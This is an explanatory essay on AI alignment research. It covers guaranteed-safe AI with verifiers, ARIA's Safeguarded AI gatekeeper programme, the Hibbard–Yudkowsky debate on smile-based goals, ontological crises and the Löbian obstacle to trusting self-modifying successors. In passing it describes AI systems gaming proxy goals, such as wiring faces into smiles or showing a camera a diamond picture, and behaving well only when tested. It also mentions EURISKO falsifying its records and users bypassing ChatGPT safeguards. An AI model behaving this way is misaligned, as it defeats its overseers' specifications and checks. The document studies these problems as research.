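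These examples count against Gwern Branwen's proposed rule that any model simple enough to understand is too simple to be useful. Byrnes suggested a weaker version, that any such model is too simple for AGI. The examples don't refute this version, because each covers a fairly narrow subject that its designers already understood. Cyc comes closer to a counterexample because it is broad and fairly readable, but it never became generally intelligent.

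Supporters of legible AGI therefore face a dilemma. When people write the symbols, their meanings are known, but Cyc's record suggests that people can't write enough of them. Machines can write far more, but then someone has to work out what they mean. Language models can help by giving the parts of a program sensible names and comments. A reader still has to check that each part does what its name suggests, but in ordinary code they can do this one function at a time.

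One participant in the discussion favoured a compromise in which developers optimise each part for a job that people can describe, rather than the whole system for results. The participant thought this would let developers build larger systems before encountering catastrophic misalignment, but that the systems might perform much worse. Training a fast network to imitate the slow, legible system could recover some of the speed, but would bring back some of the original problem.

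### A readable model as an aid to reading others

Byrnes also thinks explicit knowledge could help researchers interpret AGI, whether or not it can produce one. He once suggested paying Cycorp to publish Cyc for this purpose, though he agreed that Cyc was not on the path to AGI. By January 2026 he considered that suggestion badly out of date. He now proposes that people build the biggest and best open-source world model that humans can read, using whatever method works, including machine learning.

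He expects an AGI's own model of the world to grow to terabytes and include concepts no human has thought of. Researchers would try to match parts of the AGI's model to entries in the readable model. Each entry would have a single meaning, so "friend" in the ordinary sense and "Friend" meaning a Quaker would be separate entries.

Researchers could use the facts attached to each entry in the readable model to check whether they have matched it to the right pattern of activity in a neural network. Suppose they think a pattern stands for leaves. The entry for leaves includes the facts that they grow on trees, that many fall in autumn and that they burn when dry. If the network's predictions agree with these facts, the match is probably right. If the predictions are instead about things that people number and turn, the pattern probably stands for the pages of a book.

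This partly answers Wentworth, because the check relies on connections between concepts rather than their labels. But it works only for concepts that people already have, and an AGI's new concepts may most need explaining. Byrnes gives the project three stars out of five. He thinks there may be a 50 percent chance that AGI programmers wouldn't use such a model, or that it would be only slightly better than a mediocre one.

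One reader responded to his original proposal by suggesting that researchers get similar knowledge from language models instead. GPTKB has since shown that this is cheap, but its entries include the language model's mistakes. Checking a language model against facts it had supplied itself would also be circular.

### Guaranteed safe AI

If nobody can read an AI system, it may still be possible to prove something about what it does. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts:

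- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a means of showing that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. It may produce a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

For example, an AI might control a water tank by deciding once a minute whether to open or close the inlet valve. In its world model, an open valve adds 5 litres a minute and people use between 1 and 3. Its specification is that the tank must always hold between 10 and 100 litres.

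The AI is a neural network that nobody understands. A simple program passes its commands to the valve, except that it always closes the valve above 96 litres and always opens it below 13. If the tank starts within its limits, there are three cases to check:

1. Between 13 and 96 litres, the AI decides. If it opens the valve, the level rises by 2 to 4 litres, to 100 at most. If it closes the valve, the level falls by 1 to 3 litres, to 10 at least.
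2. Above 96 litres, the program closes the valve. The level falls by 1 to 3 litres, so it stays above 93.
3. Below 13 litres, the program opens the valve. The level rises by 2 to 4 litres, so it stays below 17.

In every case, the tank is still within its limits a minute later. The same reasoning applies to every minute after that, so the tank always stays within the specification.

The proof doesn't depend on anything inside the neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise leave open how developers produce the AI. Because the explicit parts can surround a learned system, their proposal isn't an argument for hand-built intelligence.

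This approach does have roots in symbolic AI. Dalrymple and colleagues say the first system with this three-part design was arguably the General Problem Solver, which Newell and Simon described in 1961. They add that a symbolic planner can act as its own verifier, because it can construct a plan that reaches the goal and satisfies the specification. Classical planners work only if every fact is either true or false and every action has a predictable result, but researchers have extended them to handle chance.

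The case for proof rests partly on the weakness of testing. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests also provide little evidence about situations unlike those tested, and a deceptive system might behave well only when it detected a test. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridges. About 25 percent of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

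They grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide. These are some of the grades:

| Part | Weak | Stronger | Very strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A learned simulator that nobody can read | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Models with a proof that they follow from the laws of physics |
| Specification | The intuitions of human judges | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts |
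| Verifier | Improvised tests | An automated search for inputs that cause failures | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

### Other ways to build in a guarantee

Stuart Russell has argued for what he calls well-founded AI. He wants designers to build systems from components whose meaning they understand, and to combine the components in ways that let designers work out how the whole system will behave. One of his main tools is probabilistic programming, which he and his colleagues used to help monitor the ban on nuclear tests. Their model describes how earthquakes and explosions produce signals, how the signals travel and how stations sometimes miss them. An inference method then works back from the recordings to the events that probably caused them. A geophysicist can question any of the model's assumptions without understanding the rest of the software.

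Russell doesn't want designers to write a fixed goal into the AI. In a framework he helped develop, a person and an AI play a game in which they receive the same reward, but the AI must learn from the person what earns it. Designers could then try to prove that the AI will benefit the person. Such a proof may need assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to their preferences, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that methods for learning preferences are often very sensitive to such assumptions.

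The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want to extend proofs down to the hardware. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of computer chips. In one such attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change, whereas a proof about software normally assumes that memory keeps what the software stored.

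Tegmark and Omohundro would start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a physics-based proof that it works as specified and reveals any tampering. Engineers would then combine these into larger systems. Some of their proposed products are fairly modest, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. They also propose AI hardware that works only in a certain place or for a limited time, which could restrict a dangerous AI without anyone having to understand its goals.

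Selmer Bringsjord, a logician at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, is closer to the tradition of hand-built AI. He wants robots to perform an action only if they can prove it is permissible under an ethical code that people have written in a formal logic. In an example he and two colleagues published in 2006, two robots care for two hospital patients. One patient is on life support, and the other is in severe pain and needs an expensive drug. Under a harsh utilitarian code, the robots must switch off the life support and delay the drug, while a more ordinary code forbids both.

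The robots' reasoning would be equally valid under either code, so the method can ensure that they obey a code but not that the code is good. A robot also needs correct facts, since it can't apply a rule about pain if it can't tell who is in pain. If its knowledge were like Cyc's, most of its premises would be true only by default, so its proofs would not guarantee that their conclusions were true.

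### Turning trained networks into code

Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest letting a neural network learn a task and then replacing it with an ordinary program. Suppose a small network has learned to add two binary numbers, one column at a time from the right. After each column, it updates a few internal numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. Researchers could proceed as follows:

1. They run the network on many sums and record its internal numbers after each column.
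2. They find that the recordings fall into two tight clusters, A and B.
3. They work out when the network moves between clusters. It goes from A to B only when both digits are 1, and from B to A only when both are 0.
4. They recognise this as carrying. A means there is nothing to carry, and B means carry one.
5. They write a program that follows the same rule.

For each column, the program needs only three lines:

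```
total = a + b + carry
digit = total % 2
carry = total // 2
```

The second line gives the remainder after dividing by two, and the third gives the number of whole twos. Mathematicians can prove that the code works for numbers of any length, which testing could never show for the network. In 2024 Eric Michaud, Tegmark and others tried an automated method of this kind on 62 small tasks and got working programs for 32 of them.

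The method suits tasks for which a short program exists. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) illustrates the limit with a physicist who has discovered a way to steer a rocket. The physicist can usually program that method, but can't program the exact method they use to recognise their own mother. An AI restricted to what it can express in verified code would similarly lose some of its abilities. That loss might be acceptable in a rocket for the sake of safety, but a household robot needs to recognise people, so it would probably have to keep a neural network for vision.

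The world model may often be easier to make readable than the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They think only experience will show which is easier to make readable in a given field.

### Modelling the world and defining harm

The water tank could still overflow even if the proof about it is correct, because a faulty valve might let in more water than the model allows, or the level sensor might stick. The water could also become undrinkable without violating the specification, which covers only the quantity. These gaps are small for a tank, but critics think they would be enormous for an AGI.

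Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs about the physical world can only be rough approximations that hold for short periods. Omohundro replied that engineers already design bridges that stay up for a long time, and that a proof could at least confirm that a design follows the engineers' rules. Anyone could check the proof, so nobody would have to rely on an expert who might be incompetent or corrupt. This is a real advantage, but engineers learned their rules from long experience with bridges, including many that fell down, and nobody has comparable experience with AGI.

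Dalrymple and colleagues respond that a world model should include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε. An AI proved safe for n steps within the model should then be safe in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the tank, a one-in-a-million chance of error each minute reduces the guarantee to 59 percent over a year, while a one-in-a-billion chance gives 99.95 percent. The guarantee is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of ε, which has to come from evidence or judgement.

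They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then accurate world models must be possible. But this would show only that the AI had such a model, while a trustworthy verifier needs one that people can check. Byrnes's worry about size applies here too. Finally, they respond that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is true, and it makes mistaken assumptions easier to find, but it doesn't correct them.

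People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself be an AGI. They suggest that the verifier could instead cover a range of possible human behaviour, as the tank proof covers any use between 1 and 3 litres a minute.

Choosing the range is difficult. If people might use 10 litres a minute, no controller could stop the tank from running dry, because the valve adds only 5. Similarly, if the model allows for everything a person might do with a chatbot's answer, it may be impossible to prove that any useful answer is safe.

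Even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough to show whether a molecule is poisonous, since that also depends on facts about human cells. Engineers might prove that a DNA synthesiser will refuse every sequence on a list, but proving that it will refuse every dangerous sequence is much harder, because the danger depends on what happens later in someone's body.

Harm is also hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. Designers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs, which brings back the problem of legibility. They could also use something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, but an AI that tries hard to reduce complaints might find ways to do so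 without reducing harm.

Another option is to compare what an AI does with what would have happened otherwise. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, gives the example of limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to its probability if the AI did nothing. This is much more precise than "do no harm", but it makes doing nothing safe by definition. A robot lifeguard that ignored a drowning swimmer would satisfy the rule. To prevent this, its designers would have to specify the robot's duty to the swimmer.

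Defenders answer that many uses don't need a complete account of human values. A specification for a delivery robot might cover only collisions and speed. Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it then has no reason to do more. They expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticising them, and finding cases where two versions conflict. This approach seems realistic for narrow systems, but an AGI could do so many different things that a few narrow rules would leave most of its behaviour unrestricted. A proof about its current version also might not apply after it rewrote itself.

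### Where the research stood in 2026

The verifier had made the most visible progress. Proving software correct used to take experts years, but there were some successes. Ammann cites a US defence programme that ran verified components, including the core of an operating system, on real machines, one of them a helicopter with people on board. The components withstood sustained attacks by testers. But the effort did not scale well to larger systems.

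AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives a sense of the scale. No person could read that much, but a proof checker can verify it, so people can trust a proof without following it.

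People who rely on formal verification still need to know exactly what it proves. Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification, but observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can still have bugs, and that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme directed by Dalrymple. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a verified "gatekeeper".

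In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled a competition that would have funded a specialised machine-learning team because general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected. He expected many of the abilities the team would have developed to appear soon anyway, and thought he would probably have rejected all the applicants. The programme moved £18 million from this work to tools for modelling and proof.

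ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on AI that controls physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer alternative to offering powerful AI through a general chat interface. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann took over from Dalrymple in 2026, and according to her plan, published that May, timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme, due to end in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, partly by using AI to produce software with proofs of its security.

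The gatekeeper idea remains untested on very powerful systems, where it matters most. ARIA changed direction before anyone had tried it on one, so these changes don't show that it can't work. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to understand and check carefully.

That part still takes a lot of human work. To find out how AI could safely help manage the supply of medicines, one ARIA team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the supply chain. This is closer to what Cyc's ontologists did than to writing proofs, although the team had to describe only one industry rather than all of common sense.

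## Whether goals written in symbols keep their meaning as a system learns and changes itself

People can check a specification line by line and still be wrong about what it will lead an AI to do. They may have left a gap in it. The AI may later adopt a theory of the world in which the specification's terms no longer refer to anything, or it may replace itself with a successor that has different goals. Critics have raised all these problems against hand-built AI, but it is not clear that learned systems avoid them.

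### A rule against harming people

Suppose a programmer wants a household robot never to harm anyone, and writes this rule in a simplified form of CycL:

```
(implies
  (and (isa ?X Person)
       (harms ?ACT ?X))
  (forbidden ?ACT))
```

The rule has no effect yet, because nothing tells the engine which actions count as `harms`. The programmer therefore adds a definition, in which `iff` means "if and only if":

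```
(iff (harms ?ACT ?X)
  (thereExists ?E
    (and (causes ?ACT ?E)
         (isa ?E BodilyInjury)
         (happensTo ?E ?X))))
```

Suppose a symbolic rule forbids a robot to harm people and defines harm as causing bodily injury. The rule forbids too much, because a surgeon's cut is a bodily injury, so the robot could never assist at an operation. It also forbids too little, because emptying someone's bank account causes no bodily injury.

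The programmer can try to repair the definition. An exception for injuries the person has agreed to would allow most surgery, but an unconscious patient can't agree. An exception for injuries that leave the person better off would cover that patient. It would also let the robot break a climber's leg to keep him off a dangerous mountain, and someone would still have to define "better off". If the programmer adds financial losses to cover theft, the definition would also forbid the robot from finding its owner a cheaper plumber, because the old plumber would lose income.

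The word `causes` is just as troublesome, because the robot rarely knows for certain what an action will cause. If the rule forbids any action that might injure someone, the robot can't boil water. The rule could instead allow actions with at most a one-in-a-million chance of injury. But a robot that takes 10,000 actions a day, each at that limit and independent of the others, would have a 97 percent chance of injuring someone within a year.

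Even `Person` has unclear boundaries. Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage, died in 2005 after a long legal fight over whether to remove her feeding tube. In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky imagines showing an AI pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. However well the AI learned to tell the living from the dead, it could not work out from the pictures whether ending Schiavo's life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that make her case hard would not have affected how anyone labeled the pictures. A Greek philosopher who wrote a definition of "living person" by hand would have left out those considerations for the same reason.

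Writing default rules and correcting them later, as Cyc's staff did, works well if mistakes do little harm and people keep control of the corrections. It is much less safe with a powerful system that searches for the best way to reach a goal, because the search may find a gap in the rules that nobody has noticed. EURISKO's war-game fleets won largely because the program found such gaps in the game's rules.

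### Hibbard's proposal and the smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, also thought rules were the wrong way to protect people. He considered Asimov's Laws hopelessly ambiguous and wanted to give machines good motives instead. In a 2001 article he proposed building simple machines that would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Developers would then hard-wire the result of that learning into more intelligent machines as their values.

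Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence built this way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. He illustrated the worry with a story about the US Army, though he had never found its source and said it might not be true. In the story, researchers trained a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then classified another 100 photos perfectly. In the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance, because all the researchers' tank photos had been taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

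The training photos did not determine which of the two things the network would learn. Even with tiny images, labels can leave many possibilities open. There are 16 possible black-and-white images of two pixels by two, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If a person labels 10 of the images, 64 of those ways still fit every label. At 256 pixels on a side, there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, and no set of labels could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. How a system classifies the rest depends on how it generalises.

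In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) said that Yudkowsky's scenario contradicted itself because it required an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. He said that even simple neural networks could learn to tell them apart.

He made a stronger version of this argument in a mailing-list message of June 2006. He argued that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act in ways that earn it reward, is a general framework, so the failure of one primitive network does not discredit it. He thought human brains work this way. Yudkowsky therefore had to accept either that reinforcement learning could not produce intelligence, in which case a system based on it was no threat, or that it could, in which case he had to explain why such a system would fail at something people do all the time. People constantly rely on one another to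 classify things in the same way, and they agree overwhelmingly about what is human. He concluded that a sufficiently intelligent system rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications will learn to agree with them, though, like any person, it will differ from some people on borderline cases.

Hibbard had also given up hard-wiring by then. In his 2004 version, one set of processes keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, and the people it currently recognises reward it for getting this right. Another set learns how to act, with human happiness as its reward. He thought nobody could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever, so designers could only make it more likely.

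Yudkowsky first replied earlier that month that Hibbard had misunderstood how an AI relates to its program. "The AI *is* the code," he said, so nobody hands it the code and asks whether it reflects what the programmers meant. He accepted that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley from a face, but argued that it could notice the difference and still put both in the same category. People classifying art group the Mona Lisa with smiling faces, although they know that she is made of paint.

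He added that while the AI is weak, it can't make molecular smileys, so nobody has a reason to tell it that they don't count. By the time it can make them, it may be too powerful to correct. He thought Hibbard's 2004 version had the same flaw and could lead to vast numbers of tiny speakers playing sounds of approval.

Hibbard has the stronger argument about recognition. A system capable of taking over the galaxy would almost certainly know what people mean by "smile", so it is fair to call a mistake about this "stupid". But knowing what people mean does not by itself make a system pursue it. If its developers have fixed an early smile detector as its goal, it can understand exactly how the detector differs from their intentions and still try to set it off. Yudkowsky says that even a perfect smile detector would not be enough, because a powerful AI could score well by wiring people's faces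 into permanent smiles.

Hibbard's revised proposal partly answers this, because the system keeps learning what people mean after it becomes intelligent. Its weak point is the phrase "currently recognised". If the system ever counts a million chirping speakers as people, their approval will help confirm the mistake. The design therefore depends on the system's recognition of humans staying roughly accurate at every stage, even when the system could gain from making it less accurate.

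Hibbard also suggested several conditions on how the system should value happiness. One was to give a dead person the lowest possible score. Suppose two people score 10 and 2 out of 10, for an average of 6. Killing the second person would raise the average to 10 if the dead did not count, but would lower it to 5 if they scored 0. This condition removes the incentive to kill unhappy people, but it also gives the system a strong reason to keep people alive when they want to refuse treatment. Although Hibbard started out by rejecting rules, his conditions resemble the exceptions to the harm rule.

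Specification is a problem for any capable system. Yudkowsky thought that neither labelled examples nor definitions written by people could fully convey a concept like "good". A hand-written definition probably covers ordinary cases less well than a learned system does, because its author has to think of each consideration, while a learned system can pick up some that nobody could put into words. But a critic can read the written definition and find the clause that allows the robot to break the climber's leg, whereas the army researchers had no clause to read.

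### A goal in an outdated theory

A definition may stop working when the system changes how it describes the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature. The agent has learned classical physics, in which temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If its builders replace this theory with a quantum one, which may not mention atoms at all, the agent's goal no longer has a clear meaning, a problem de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

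Such an agent has a utility function, which gives each possible state of the world a number, with higher numbers for better states. De Blanc proposes translating each state in the new theory into a state, or a mixture of states, in the old one. The agent can then use its old utility function to value the translation.

He tested this on a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right and see whether it is at either end, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares.

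To translate between the models, de Blanc's program searches for two maps, one from the new model to the old and one back. It scores them by using each model to predict the other. For instance, it translates a square in the new corridor into the old one, predicts the effect of a step there, and translates the result back. If the result differs from what the new model predicts directly, the maps get a worse score. The program also checks that both models predict the same observations. It starts with random maps and makes small changes that improve the score.

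The second and third columns of this table come from the best of ten runs. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, which is to stand on the third of the original four squares.

| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
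| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For de Blanc's own goal, the agent goes to the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. With the other goal, it goes to the fourth square. The old third square was both third from the left and next to the right-hand end. These are different squares in the new corridor, and the map sends the agent to the one next to the right-hand end. If the programmers picked the old square because it was three steps from the left-hand door, the agent is now in the wrong place, and neither model records their reason.

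The translation also describes the corridor imperfectly. A step right from the middle square leads to the fourth square, but when the agent predicts the result of that step using the old model, it gives the fourth square a probability of only 36 percent and the right-hand end about 50 percent.

De Blanc wanted a translation that depends only on the structure of the two models, not their labels. McDermott's renaming of every term would not affect it, which is a strength. He called the method ad hoc, said it would take far too much computation for large models, and did not solve cases in which the agent gets new sensors. His main achievement was stating the problem precisely enough for others to work on it.

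### Diamonds without carbon atoms

The best-known example of an ontological crisis is an AI that wants to make as much diamond as possible. Researchers chose this goal because it seems so much easier to define than harm or happiness. Diamond consists of carbon atoms, each bound to four other carbon atoms. *Ontology identification*, a page on LessWrong, imagines an AI whose model of the world stores each atom with a number for its type and a list of its neighbours. Carbon is type 6, so an atom in a diamond might look like this:

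```
(atom A1 6 (A2 A3 A4 A5))
```

The AI's goal is to maximise the number of type-6 atoms that have exactly four type-6 neighbours. It then discovers nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no objects of type 6. Every plan therefore scores zero, including one that would create a mountain of diamond.

People would say that a carbon atom has turned out to have six protons in its nucleus and electrons around it, and would change the definition. *Ontology identification* calls this the utility rebinding problem and says nobody has a general formula for it. Programmers who know nuclear physics could fix this case in advance, but physicists may one day find something more basic than quantum fields.

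Preventing the AI from adopting a new theory does not help much. Suppose it has unlimited computing power but can only consider theories in which atoms are the basic ingredients of the world. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest theory still open to it may be that a gigantic computer, made of basic atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to its camera. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that contains the computer, and nobody knows what this would lead it to do in ours.

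Some choices in rebinding a goal are value judgments. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same chemical bonds. A definition of carbon written without knowledge of neutrons doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts. *Ontology identification* compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees. Someone who has always valued whole human minds learns that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have many but not all of them. Redefining `Person` in terms of brain regions would decide how much to care about chimpanzees, perhaps without the definition's author noticing.

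The AI could sensibly ask its programmers what to do, but it would have to be able to find them. If it also identifies people by the arrangement of their atoms, it may be unable to recognize its programmers under the new theory.

An AI might face this problem long before it does original physics, because it could find a more efficient way to represent things it already knows about. Cyc went through such a change when its team moved from frames to a richer logic. This caused no crisis, because people did the translating and Cyc had no ambitious goal that depended on the old format. A system whose categories only people can change is therefore fairly safe from ontological crises, but De Blanc points out that it also won't be very powerful.

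*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the alignment reference site Arbital, separates two difficulties that need different answers. One, which affects every system equally, is that people may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* likewise includes ontological crises among the problems of any agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

The other difficulty is that people may know what diamonds are but be unable to find them in the AI's model. This problem is usually worse in learned systems. A programmer can search an explicit model for something made of six particles of one kind and six of another, bound to four others like it, and could repeat the search after each change of theory. In a neural network, researchers first have to discover how it represents particles, if it does so at all. They could define diamond as whatever causes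 pictures of diamonds, but they would still need to find those causes in the model. If they simply rewarded the AI for seeing such pictures, it might hold a picture of a diamond up to its camera.

One disadvantage of hand-written goals is that they can fail abruptly. When `type 6` disappears, the count drops to zero. A learned system's concept of a diamond may instead shift gradually as it learns chemistry, and might end up close to what people want. But a sudden failure is easier to notice, and developers could program the AI to stop whenever its goal refers to a category that its model no longer contains.

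The human case gives some grounds for optimism. Most of us learn at school that our friends are made of atoms, and few of us stop caring about them. This shows that a mind can change its theory of the world and keep roughly the same values, and De Blanc suggested studying how people manage it. But human values evolved alongside human ways of seeing the world, and an AI's values may not fit its model of the world so well.

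### Löb's theorem

A self-modifying AI also has to judge whether its next version will pursue the same goal. Under the most cautious policy, it would change itself only after proving that the change is safe. This policy appeals to people who share Yudkowsky's worry that small risks add up over many modifications, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 poses a problem for it.

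Let T be a formal theory that can do basic arithmetic and describe its own proofs. Löb showed that for any statement P, if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T also proves P. T can therefore prove the seemingly natural principle "if T proves a statement, the statement is true" only for statements it can already prove.

The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Call it L: "If T proves L, then P is true."

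1. Assume that T proves "if T proves P, then P is true".
2. If T proved L, it could also prove that it had done so, since checking a proof is a mechanical task. From L and that fact, it could deduce P.
3. T can follow the reasoning in step 2. It therefore proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
4. Combining this with the assumption, T proves "if T proves L, then P is true". But that is L itself, so T has proved L.
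5. T can now confirm that it has proved L, and it deduces P.

Let P be the false statement that 0 equals 1. If T could prove that it never proves P, then by Löb's theorem it would prove P. So a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, which is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Trusting a successor

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show how this affects an AI. Their agent has a safe fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but untrusted component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a proof in T that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. If a checker finds the proof valid, the agent acts on the suggestion. Otherwise, it takes the fallback action. Anyone who believes T's theorems can conclude that the agent will do at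 least as well as its fallback.

Suppose the agent wants to replace itself with a faster version of the same design. It has to prove that this is safe, and the obvious argument is short:

1. The successor will depart from its fallback only if it has a proof in T that the alternative is at least as good.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So the successor will do at least as well as its fallback.

People find this convincing, but the agent can't prove the second step in T. By Löb's theorem, it could do so only if T already proved that every possible action was at least as good as the fallback, including the disastrous ones. The agent therefore rejects a plainly harmless improvement. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls this the Löbian obstacle, and uses "tiling" for an agent that approves successors much like itself, including in their goals, so that the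 pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

If the agent knew exactly what its successor would do, it could avoid the problem by checking each action. But a successor is useful mainly because it will find good actions the agent hasn't thought of, so the agent needs to trust the successor's method of choosing actions without knowing which ones it will choose.

Simply adding an axiom that lets the agent trust its future versions makes matters worse. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that wants to press a button at some point and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or find a good argument that a later version will. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it can wait. Every version reasons like this, so none presses the button. A solution has to let the agent trust its successors enough to improve itself, but not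 so much that it puts off acting forever.

### Partial solutions

One approach gives each version of the agent a slightly weaker theory than the one before. The weakest theory, T₀, consists of the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ adds the principle that T₀'s theorems are true, T₂ adds the same principle for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and can't justify another. Fallenstein and Soares do not find this very satisfactory.

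They consider another result more promising. Logicians can construct an endless sequence of theories in which each theory proves that the next one's conclusions are true, as long as those conclusions concern things a computer could check up to any given time, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". An agent using these theories could justify rewriting itself any number of times. This is a significant advance because many safety conditions have this form. But the agent must still prove things about its environment, and few facts about kitchens or hospitals are certain enough to prove.

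Another possible way to avoid the problem is to reason with probabilities. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to agents that reason probabilistically. But an early attempt to use probabilities allowed almost the same endless procrastination.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs that certain agents would have no reason to modify themselves. These agents choose whatever they would have wanted to commit to in advance. The simplest result hardly involves trust, because it covers an agent that settles all its future choices in one calculation at the start. For any plan in which this agent modifies itself, another plan leads to the same outward behaviour without the modification, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself.

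A more realistic result covers an agent that makes each decision when it arises, but this result needs much stronger assumptions. The environment must not reward or punish the agent for how it thinks, and each modification may change only one of the agent's responses. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, shows that errors in these estimates do not multiply. If the estimates are off by at most a small amount, no self-modification looks better by more than that amount. The remaining task is to show that the errors shrink as the agent learns.

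Programmers can also avoid some of the difficulty by keeping a fixed checker outside the part that changes. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, cites EURISKO as an early system that could modify itself in rich ways but that nobody could govern. In Amin's design, any person or program may propose a change, but a small trusted gate admits the change only if it comes with a proof that it meets a set policy.

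Amin built a working example in which a program can change how its own language applies functions. One proposed change makes a number at the start of an expression multiply the numbers after it, so `(2 3 4)` gives 24. The gate accepts this change because there is a proof that existing programs work as before. For example, `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

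The gate checks each change separately, so the system never has to prove in general that its successors will reason correctly. The gate itself can be changed, but only through another gate one level up. A policy like Amin's would have stopped EURISKO's self-crediting heuristics from falsifying its records, provided someone had thought to protect those records. It gives much less assurance about a system that tries to replace its gates with entirely different ones, or about changes whose safety depends on the outside world.

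### How far the problem extends beyond proofs

In its strict form, the Löbian obstacle affects only systems that require proof, so it is mostly a problem for symbolic AI. EURISKO rewrote its heuristics without proving anything, and companies train new neural networks without waiting for a proof. The obstacle mainly hinders designers who want a guarantee, and it does not prevent dangerous systems from improving themselves.

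Critics of this research have pointed out that engineers routinely prove useful facts about programs, even though no method can settle every question about every program. They suggested requiring a safety proof for each change. This is reasonable for many changes, and Amin's example does it. It does not help when the change installs a successor that will judge later changes for itself, which is the case Fallenstein and Soares start with.

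They argue that the problem also arises outside formal logic, because the button example only requires an agent to trust its successor's reasoning. They expect self-improving AIs to use formal logic at least when seeking high confidence in a successor's code. Demski and colleagues apply the same mathematics to people deciding whether to trust an AI and to an AI deciding whether to let people change it. The general problem takes a cruder form in learned systems, because their developers can test a successor but can't yet prove much about its goals.

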